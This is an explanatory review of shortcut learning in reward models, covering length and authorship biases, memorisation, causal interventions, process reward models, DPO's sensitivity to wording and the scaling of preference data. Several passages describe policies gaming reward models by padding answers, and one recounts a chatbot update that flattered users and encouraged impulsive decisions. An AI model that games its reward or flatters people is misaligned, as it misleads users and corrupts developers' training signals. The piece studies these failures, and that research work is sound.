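# Shortcut learning in reward models, and whether explicit reasoning helps them generalise better than more data does

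## What a reward model learns from preference data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another model, such as a chatbot's answers. To train it, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask them to mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choice. Developers then use its scores to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. They use a reward model because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer that a training run produces.

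Good answers are often longer than bad ones or more confident in tone, but these surface features do not make them good. A reward model can predict human choices well by relying on such features, and it then fails when a long, confident answer is wrong. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They disagree about how to fix it, particularly about whether a reward model gains more from additional human choices or from reasoning explicitly about the answers before judging them.

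### Collecting preference pairs

Each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, two outputs for it, and a label indicating which output someone preferred. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy.

Developers collect preference pairs in different ways. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the replies as they went. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to 21 models. Each opening message drew almost four replies on average, and the judgements yield about 57,900 pairs. The
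part of Community used in the paper has fewer people (about 770) but four replies at every turn, which gives 137,000 pairs. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from the forum StackExchange instead of hired annotators. Its pairs, about 15 million in total, each consist of two randomly drawn replies to a question with different net votes, and the reply with the higher net vote counts as the preferred one.

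To turn labels into scores, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output y for a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y1 to y2 depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. If y_w is the preferred output and y_l the other, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

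−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. A pair with equal rewards costs 0.69. A lead of 2 for the preferred output brings the cost down to 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the wrong output raises it to 2.13. The loss contains no term for why someone preferred y_w. Any feature that widens the gap in the right direction lowers it, whether or not the feature had anything to do with the choice.

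### Training or selecting the policy's outputs

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The divergence measures how much the two policies' distributions over answers differ. The penalty discourages large differences because the reward model was trained only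 on answers of a certain kind, and its scores become less reliable the further the policy moves away from them.

A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy directly to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss with an implicit reward, β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy's probability for the answer and π_ref is the reference policy's. Because DPO uses the same loss and data as ordinary reward models, results about what it learns from preference pairs are also relevant to them.

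### Kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model outputs one number and no text. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that maps the model's internal state at the end of the answer to a single value. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar models as still the standard choice in training from human feedback, but objects that they compress very different kinds of preferences into one number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that nobody can tell from the number why an answer received it. They also argue that the new layer gives the language model a task unlike the one it originally learned, which can distort what it knows and make it less reliable on unfamiliar data.

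A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text. A verdict-only judge writes only the verdict ("the first answer is better"), while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. A rationale is a stated reason for a preference, whether a person or a model wrote it. To get a graded score from a generative model, developers can use the probability it assigns to a word such as "yes". Pan and colleagues say that generative models generalise better than scalar ones. But a generative model does not have to reason, so comparing a scalar model with a reasoning judge mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the reasoning.

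Reward models also differ in how much of an answer they judge at once. An outcome reward model judges the whole output or its final answer, while a process reward model checks each step of a solution. Checking steps matters in mathematics because a language model can reach the right result by faulty steps. Step labels are harder to obtain than preference labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups their sources into human annotation, automated labelling and mixtures of the two. One common automated method continues the solution many times from a given step and records how often the continuations reach the correct answer. Pan and colleagues point out that this estimates whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is sound. Process reward models can be scalar or generative.

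### Shortcuts and reward hacking

The idea of a shortcut comes from work on image and text classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped a range of known failures under this name. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically (out-of-distribution data). For example, one classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach, because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass.

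Geirhos and colleagues used a toy example to show why ordinary testing does not catch shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. A rule based on shape would have fit the training images equally well. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that making a dataset orders of magnitude larger does not remove opportunities for shortcuts, because the bias that creates them persists.

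Ye and colleagues applied the idea of shortcut learning to reward models, using "shortcut" to mean a feature that predicts the preference label in the training data but does not make an output better. Length, flattery and formatting are familiar candidates. They formally divide what a model can detect in an answer into spurious attributes and quality features, with the true reward depending only on the quality features. Shortcut learning shows up as a sharp fall in the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly when the spurious attributes no longer correlate with the preferred answers but the distribution of quality features is unchanged.

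In reward hacking, a policy raises its score from the reward model without getting better. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the policy maximises a proxy reward while the true reward falls. It cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, in general, a proxy is safe from this only in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. A shortcut gives the policy something specific to exploit. If the reward model favours long answers, reinforcement learning will find padding, which is easier than improving the answer. Training the policy also changes the distribution of answers, and the shortcut fails on the new distribution. Length may have been a fair sign of thoroughness in answers that nobody had optimised for length, but it stops being one as soon as a policy is trained on a reward that favours it.

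A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before launch, offline test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update.

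### Length and content: a worked example

A small calculation shows how a shortcut can be the best possible solution to the training problem. Suppose a reward model can extract two cues from a preference pair: which answer is longer, and which seems to have better content. In the training data, the longer answer is preferred in 95% of pairs, and the answer the model judges to have better content is preferred in 80%. Assume the two cues are independent given the preference, so the model's judgement of content is no more likely to mislead in pairs where length misleads than in other pairs.

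The percentages are invented, but the bias runs in the same direction in real preference datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on work by Singhal and colleagues, reports that longer answers are systematically over-represented among the preferred answers in these datasets.

Write each cue as +1 if it points to the first answer and −1 if it points to the second, and let the difference in reward be a weighted sum of the two. For independent cues, Bayes' rule says that the log-odds add up, and a cue that is right with probability p contributes ln(p/(1 − p)). The Bradley–Terry formula converts log-odds into a probability, so these contributions are exactly the weights that minimise the loss:

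- length: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- content: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

Length has the larger weight, so the model follows length whenever the cues conflict. Out of 100 training pairs, both cues point to the preferred answer in 76, length alone does in 19, content alone in 4, and neither in 1. Following length gives the right answer in 19 of the 23 conflicts, so the model scores 95% in training and on any held-out pairs with the same mix.

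When the better answer is equally likely to be shorter or longer, length is uninformative and the model's accuracy drops to 50%. Its reading of the content is still correct in 80% of pairs, but this never changes the verdict because length outweighs content whenever the two conflict. A model that used content alone would be 80% accurate in both settings, but a developer who compared the two models on held-out training data would still choose the one that scored 95%.

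Minimising the loss also pushes the model towards relying on length. A model that uses only content cannot get its average Bradley–Terry loss below 0.50, while one that uses only length can reach 0.20. Using both cues can lower the loss to 0.16.

### Why more of the same data does not help

The weights in the example depend on two proportions, 0.95 and 0.8, and not on the number of pairs. The standard error of the first proportion is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and about 0.02 with a million. The extra data therefore make the estimate of the 2.94 weight more precise, but do not make the weight smaller.

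Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result for DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They treat the policy's implicit reward as a weighted sum of features, which turns DPO into logistic regression on the differences between two answers, as in the example. A spurious feature can then gain weight either because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with the features that matter and takes over some of their weight. Both effects depend only on the distribution the pairs come from. They also split the error in a new setting into an estimation term, which shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, and a shift term, which stays the same size. The shift term comes from the weight on spurious features whose correlations have changed in the new setting.

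The proof covers only models of this simple form, close to their starting point, and it allows for exceptions in which the two effects cancel out. One exception is relevant to the remedies. If length were connected to the label only through content, and the model could measure that content exactly, ordinary statistical theory implies that enough Bradley–Terry data would drive the length weight to zero. In the example, the length weight stays nonzero because length carries information about the label that the model's measure of content does not.

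Moya and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds outside the theory. They trained neural networks on data with a spurious correlation and tested them on data in which it was reversed. Accuracy stayed at around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to their summary, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. In a second experiment, they had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choose between two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age merely correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of new cases of the same kind, in 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and in 64% when the correlation was reversed. This drop is smaller than the one from 95% to 50%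 above, so the model had kept substantial weight on the relevant features. Both experiments are synthetic. In real preference data, nobody can separate the two kinds of feature so cleanly, and a larger dataset rarely has exactly the same mix as a smaller one.

### Two ways out, and perhaps a third

Changing either of the two proportions in the example can make the model follow content whenever content and length conflict. If the developer collects different comparisons, in which length agrees with preference in only 60% of pairs, the length weight falls to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, below the 1.39 for content. If the pairs stay the same but the model judges content correctly in 97% of them, the content weight rises to ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48, above the 2.94 for length.

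| Setting | Length weight | Content weight | Score in training | Score where length is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 2.94 | 1.39 | 95% | 50% |
| Length agrees in 60% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Content read correctly in 97% | 2.94 | 3.48 | 97% | 97% |

Better comparisons lower the score on the training data from 95% to 80%, so a developer who watches only that score will think the model has got worse. Better reading raises both scores but leaves the length weight unchanged. When the model cannot distinguish two answers by their content, it will still give the longer one a 95% chance of being preferred, compared with 60% with the better comparisons. A policy trained against the model with better reading can therefore still earn reward by padding its answers.

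A third possibility is to add a written reason to the label. In 76 of the 100 original pairs, the preferred answer wins on both cues. Each of these pairs raises both weights by the same amount, because the label alone doesn't show which cue mattered. If the annotator also wrote that the losing answer had a date wrong, that would be evidence that the cue that mattered was content. *RRC* (2026) trains generative reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 labelled preference examples with written human feedback, and uses the feedback as rationales. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't take written reasons as input, so using them requires a different kind of training.

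### Four views of the remedy

Researchers have taken four positions based on these possibilities. The first is that more preference data is the remedy, because a large and varied enough collection will teach a model to detect flawed answers that look good on the surface. Wang and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses "may stem from insufficient training data". The second is that the choice of comparisons matters more than their number, because only pairs in which the shortcut and real quality favour different answers can reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. The third is that a reward model should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because this would make it examine the content and so read it correctly more often. The fourth is that written reasoning can follow a shortcut as easily as a bare verdict can, so training must supervise the reasons themselves.

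## The surface features that reward models rely on

### Length

Length is the best-documented shortcut in reward models for text. Researchers noticed early on that reinforcement learning made chatbots wordier. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this to the reward model, whereas most researchers had attributed it to the training algorithm. The team trained scalar reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (people's judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being instructed to be, for example, unhelpful). They then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

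Training on WebGPT raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each band. A policy that has learned to write better answers should get higher rewards at the same length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from such within-band improvement. The share was 53% on Stack, but the answers there were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

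Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it for coming close to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Its answers beat those of the original policy 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for a policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human annotators, and they may favour long answers themselves. That cannot fully explain the results, because taking the longest of eight answers from the original policy gave even longer text on WebGPT but won only 48% of the time.

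The preference labels themselves lean only slightly towards length. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer in a pair was the preferred one, and how strongly the trained model's reward correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt:

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward–length correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
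|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

A cue that is right in 55.7% of pairs deserves a weight of only 0.23 by the formula from the worked example. A model that could judge content correctly in just 60% of pairs would give content more weight (0.41). The correlation of 0.72 therefore suggests that the WebGPT reward model had learned to use little else. Its behaviour during training fits this reading. The two scores stayed close together throughout training for most pairs. The preferred answer was the longer one in most of the pairs that the model separated confidently, and the shorter one in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes.

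Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length and nearly all of the model's accuracy. On Stack, the balanced model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly, so it had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, possibly because other features of the synthetic replies correlate with length.

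### Which pairs a reward model memorises

Averages over a dataset do not show which pairs a reward model ranks by a general rule and which it has simply stored. Verhoeven and colleagues separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each preference pair, it is the average probability that the model gives to the correct ranking when the pair is in its training set, minus the average when the pair is not:

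CM = E[P(correct ranking) | pair in training set] − E[P(correct ranking) | pair held out].

A pair that averages 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.90 when it is held out has a CM of 0.05. Training on it makes little difference because the other pairs teach the same rule. A pair that averages 0.90 in training and 0.20 when held out has a CM of 0.70. Models that have not seen it get it confidently wrong, so it must contradict what they learn from the rest of the data. A pair that the model always gets wrong has a low CM too, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

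Estimating the averages requires many models. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other 5. For both PRISM and Community, they included or held out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from some of their judgements and apply them to the held-out ones.

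Verhoeven and colleagues then described every answer by 84 features, using language models as annotators. There are 28 features for emotion and sentiment, 23 for dialogue acts, 16 for behaviours such as complying, refusing or adding a disclaimer, and 9 for length and complexity. The other eight cover politeness, sycophancy and how far the chatbot presents itself as human. They added what the datasets record about users and models, and took the difference in each feature between the preferred and the rejected answer. They trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation figures from these differences, and used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each feature contributed. The network explained 52% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community. For CM itself, it explained 39% and 33%.

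The reward models mainly memorised easy pairs. PRISM's users scored each reply from 1 to 100, so the gap between two scores shows how clear the preference was. Performance rose steadily with the gap on pairs in the training set, but on other pairs the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. The models had evidently memorised individual clear cases rather than learned what makes a preference clear. They had also pushed their own scores for the two replies further apart. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages this, since raising the difference from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on a pair from 0.13 to 0.02. The PRISM models also used the gap in their training objective, which may explain part of the effect, but the effect also appeared in Community, where the models had no direct access to the gap. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead recognise obvious cases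 by general rules and memorise only the subtle or contested ones.

The second cue was which language model wrote the answer. In PRISM, which has answers from 21 language models, this was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models weren't given the names, so they must have picked up each language model's style. When a language model that was usually favoured lost, performance dropped a little on pairs from the training set and a lot on unseen ones, so the reward models had learned whose answers tend to win and memorised the exceptions.

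Community has no such cue, because one model wrote all its answers. Memorisation there was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or the topics they raised. They concluded that the reward models had memorised a by-product of how the data were collected.

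Third, the models overused length and compliance on pairs they had not seen. They did well on these pairs if the preferred answer was longer, more complex or more compliant, and had to memorise the pairs in which it was not. A separate analysis used an algorithm to find the features instead of fixing them in advance, and its results for PRISM were similar. In the pairs with the highest CM, the preferred answers were brief and sometimes a single word. The pairs that the models ranked correctly whether or not they had trained on them had long, neutral answers that did everything the user asked.

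If a developer sets aside random pairs from PRISM for testing, the same 21 language models will have written the responses in both the training and test sets, so a reward model that recognises which one wrote a response will score well. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users or entire language models.

The reward models in this study were small, and each held-out average comes from only five training runs. One pass through the data gave the best validation results, but Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three because they wanted memorisation to show. They reached the same conclusions in a smaller rerun with a three-billion-parameter model. They state that the results are associations, not estimates of what causes a reward model's score.

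### Are length and authorship legitimate evidence?

A serious objection is that surface features can be evidence of quality. A thorough answer usually needs more words than a careless one, and some language models do write better answers than others. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models broadly favoured the same writers as people did. Singhal and colleagues concede that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. A judge who cannot check every claim has good reason to use such evidence, and in the worked example the weight on length was exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes.

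A reward model whose scores rise with length may be using length itself or something that comes with it, and the correlation doesn't show which. Suppose that the long answers in a dataset have 300 words and six correct facts, while the short ones have 200 words and four. One reward model gives a point for every correct fact, and another gives a point for every 50 words. Both give the long answers 6 and the short answers 4, so their scores have the same correlation with length. But if someone pads a short answer to 300 words without adding a fact, the first model still gives it 4 and the second gives it 6.

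The padding is an intervention: it changes the cue and leaves the content as it was. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute in this way, as the average treatment effect

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

where y(1) and y(0) are the same answer with and without the attribute. Comparing the average reward of long answers with that of short ones gives a different quantity, which includes the effect of everything that differs between them. The preference labels have the same weakness. As *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one at any sample size.

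Interventions also show what a policy could exploit in training, whether by padding its answers or by copying the style of a favoured writer.

It is hard to change one cue without changing others. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that only one attribute changed, it also corrected typing errors. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its reward, but comparing the originals with the rewrites suggested that it did, because the rewrites had no typos. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites. Both had been corrected, so the effect of the corrections cancelled out, and the estimated effect of the first letter stayed near zero however many typos they added. The method relies on the side effects being the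 same in both directions and not interacting with the attribute.

When Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models of the time, they found a much smaller effect of length than simple averages suggested. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. They also compared a reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to remove its biases, including length. The successor improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

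This weakens Singhal and colleagues' case. Their correlation of 0.72 is observational, and the 2% result has a similar problem, because comparing answers of equal length removes the effect of any useful content that made answers longer, as well as the effect of padding. Their results are good evidence that reward correlated with length, but weaker evidence that length itself caused the higher reward.

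### Changing one cue at a time

More recent studies have tested surface features by changing them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models. Four were recent, including the leader on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics, where a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. Each question came with a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

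All five models failed this test, but not in the same way. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was wordy. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently went too far. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since few people want 477 words when 171 are enough, but it should not be so large that a wrong answer outscores a correct one.

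For the leading model, observation and intervention gave different results on length. Its scores rose with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.27), although Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise wordiness. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of question. But a developer who looked only at the correlation would have tried to correct the bias in the wrong direction.

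Fein and colleagues found other biases by the same approach:

- **Hedging.** They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and left the rest alone. When the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models tended to score the confident one higher.
- **Agreement with the user.** They took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model was the worst, but one of the recent models reached 58%.
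- **Position.** Moving the correct option around a multiple-choice list shifted the results by between 2% and 28%.

Their evidence on authorship is observational. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical an answer was of that model relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This agrees with what Verhoeven and colleagues found in much smaller reward models and is open to the same objection.

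Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal states over wordy solutions and subtracted the average over concise ones, which gave a direction representing wordiness. Removing that direction from the internal state before the model computes its score narrowed the length gap. Similar corrections worked for hedging and, in most of the models, for position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%. The method did not work for agreement with the user. Every correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones, so the models do not seem to represent flattery separately from correctness.

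Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracting a length penalty from the leading reward model's scores produced a policy that wrote shorter answers, as intended, but also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Developers therefore have to check for other biases when they correct one, and recent work has begun to automate the search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) edits answers in both directions, uses the resulting changes in the reward model's scores to train a second model that explains them, and builds corrective training data from the biases it finds.

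### Reward models for mathematics

In mathematics, developers can train a reward model on whether solutions are correct instead of on which ones people like. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested models of this kind, including process reward models, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They sampled 32 solutions per question, altered one part of the reward model's input, and measured how much its score changed.

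Deleting the whole question changed the reward model's scores least. Deleting half of the solution steps generally changed them more, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. The model was nearly as useful without the question. Using the model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question and to 66.1% without it.

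The deletion test alone does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that these models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it answers the question. A written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a careful human marker could often grade it without seeing the question. The candidates also came from a strong mathematics model, which presumably rarely solves the wrong problem, so the question may have revealed little about which candidate was best.

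The results of their other two tests are harder to dismiss. Changing the numbers in the question shifted scores the most, so the reward models do compare the question with the solution when both are present. But pairing a solution with a different question, which almost certainly makes the solution wrong, shifted scores less. The models seem to be more sensitive to mismatched numbers than to a mismatched subject.

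Surface features cause a different problem when the style of the solutions changes. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, to guide seven language models through mathematics problems. At each step the language model proposed five continuations, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution. This raised the accuracy of standard mathematics models by up to 75% in relative terms. It did not help reasoning models, which write long exploratory working before they answer, and lowered their accuracy by up to 14%.

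To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues tried to predict the process reward model's score from the internal state at each of its layers. For standard solutions, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the score became predictable only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' working, the second layer already explained over 60% of the variation in the score. Early layers have had little chance to process the mathematics, so this suggests that the score depends on something on the surface of the text.

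They then broke the internal state at one middle layer into 32,768 features and looked for features reliably more active on the working of reasoning models. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, and only 10 responded to mathematical content or the way people discuss it.

This 80% describes 50 features out of 32,768, not the share of the model's judgement that rests on formatting. Dontsov and colleagues picked those 50 because they distinguish one kind of text from another, and formatting is an obvious difference between the two. They did not switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. Their experiments leave little doubt that this process reward model, the only one they tested, fails to help the reasoning models they tried. It is a plausible hypothesis that formatting causes the failure.

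### Sensitivity to exact wording

The most superficial cue is the choice of words. DPO's implicit reward is based on the probabilities a language model gives to an answer. Earlier studies found that it ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately than an ordinary scalar reward model trained on the same data. One proposed reason was that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used a puzzle in which the solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Their implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single valid one.

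The difference lies in what one training step does to an answer that is not in the training data. Write h for the internal state of the network at the end of that answer, and h_w and h_l for the states at the end of the preferred and the rejected answer in the training pair. If training adjusts only the last layer, a step changes the scalar model's reward for the unseen answer in proportion to

h · (h_w − h_l).

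An unseen answer's reward rises if its internal state is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Internal states encode much of a text's meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred answer rises too.

For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the unseen answer and one from a training answer. The sign of each term depends on whether the two tokens are identical. When two different tokens could easily replace each other, making one more likely tends to make the other less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. For example, raising the probability of "agree" leaves less for "concur". Training on one wording of a good answer can therefore lower the reward of another wording with the same meaning.

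Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagree. Scalar and implicit reward models trained on these answers both ranked them perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit models to rank new wordings of the right answer below wrong ones.

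They repeated the comparison on realistic data with six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The figures are average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
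| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second row shows the effect of paraphrasing and translation, which change the words and are meant to keep the content. The scalar models lost almost nine percentage points there, so they also depend on wording, though less than the implicit models do. The third row is an exception to the general pattern. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better than the scalar ones at ranking mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Their main conclusions about scalar models also held for the verdict-only judges they tested.

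## The view that more preference data is the remedy

In the length-and-content example, extra pairs could not help because the model's ability to judge content stayed fixed at 80%. People who favour more data reject that assumption, because a neural network learns what good content looks like from preference pairs. If it learns from more pairs to notice a wrong date or a missing step, its judgement of content improves until it relies on content more than length.

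### Why verdicts alone take so many pairs

Correcting a length shortcut with more preference data may take a very large number of pairs, because only pairs in which the shorter answer won push the length weight down. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the strength of each pair's push is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose a model uses only which answer is longer, and the longer answer wins 95% of the time in its training data. The model learns to give the longer answer a 95% chance of winning. In every 100 pairs, the 95 in which the longer answer won then push the weight up with a strength of 0.05 each, and the 5 exceptions push it down with a strength of 0.95 each. Both sides total 4.75, so the length weight stops changing, and the model can improve only by learning another feature that separates the exceptions from the rest.

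So half of the total pull comes from a twentieth of the data. Each exception teaches the model very little, because its label doesn't include the reason for the verdict, and a cause stands out only when many exceptions share it. A dataset of 7,000 such pairs has 350 exceptions spread over all its topics, while one of 15 million has 750,000. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a network can also memorise the exceptions when there are few of them and training goes over them repeatedly.

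### Training on fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues tested the view most directly with WorldPM. They turned Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters into scalar reward models and trained them on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. The models saw each pair only once, so memorising it would not have helped later. Wang and colleagues looked for a power law like those language models follow when they learn to predict text. Under such a law, test loss is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the number of training pairs, so every doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage.

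The 12 test sets fall into three groups. Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains an inserted factual error, leaves something out or answers a different question. Objective tests cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge and explicit instruction following, where someone can check which answer is correct. Subjective tests use preferences without a checkable answer: votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, ratings by HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and labels from GPT-4.

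Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models overrate polished but flawed answers because they have been trained on too little data. The main evidence is that, at every model size, loss on all three adversarial test sets fell as a power law as training data increased. None of the training pairs came from these tests or closely resembled them, so the models had learned something from forum questions that carried over to chatbot answers.

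On the objective tests, the benefit of more preference pairs depended on model size. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction following, but its loss rose on harder tests of code and science. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. On the subjective tests, loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

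About 12.6 million preference pairs into training, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped and its gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and take it as a sign that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. That interpretation is speculative, because this happened once, in one run, and a drop in training loss does not show what the model learned.

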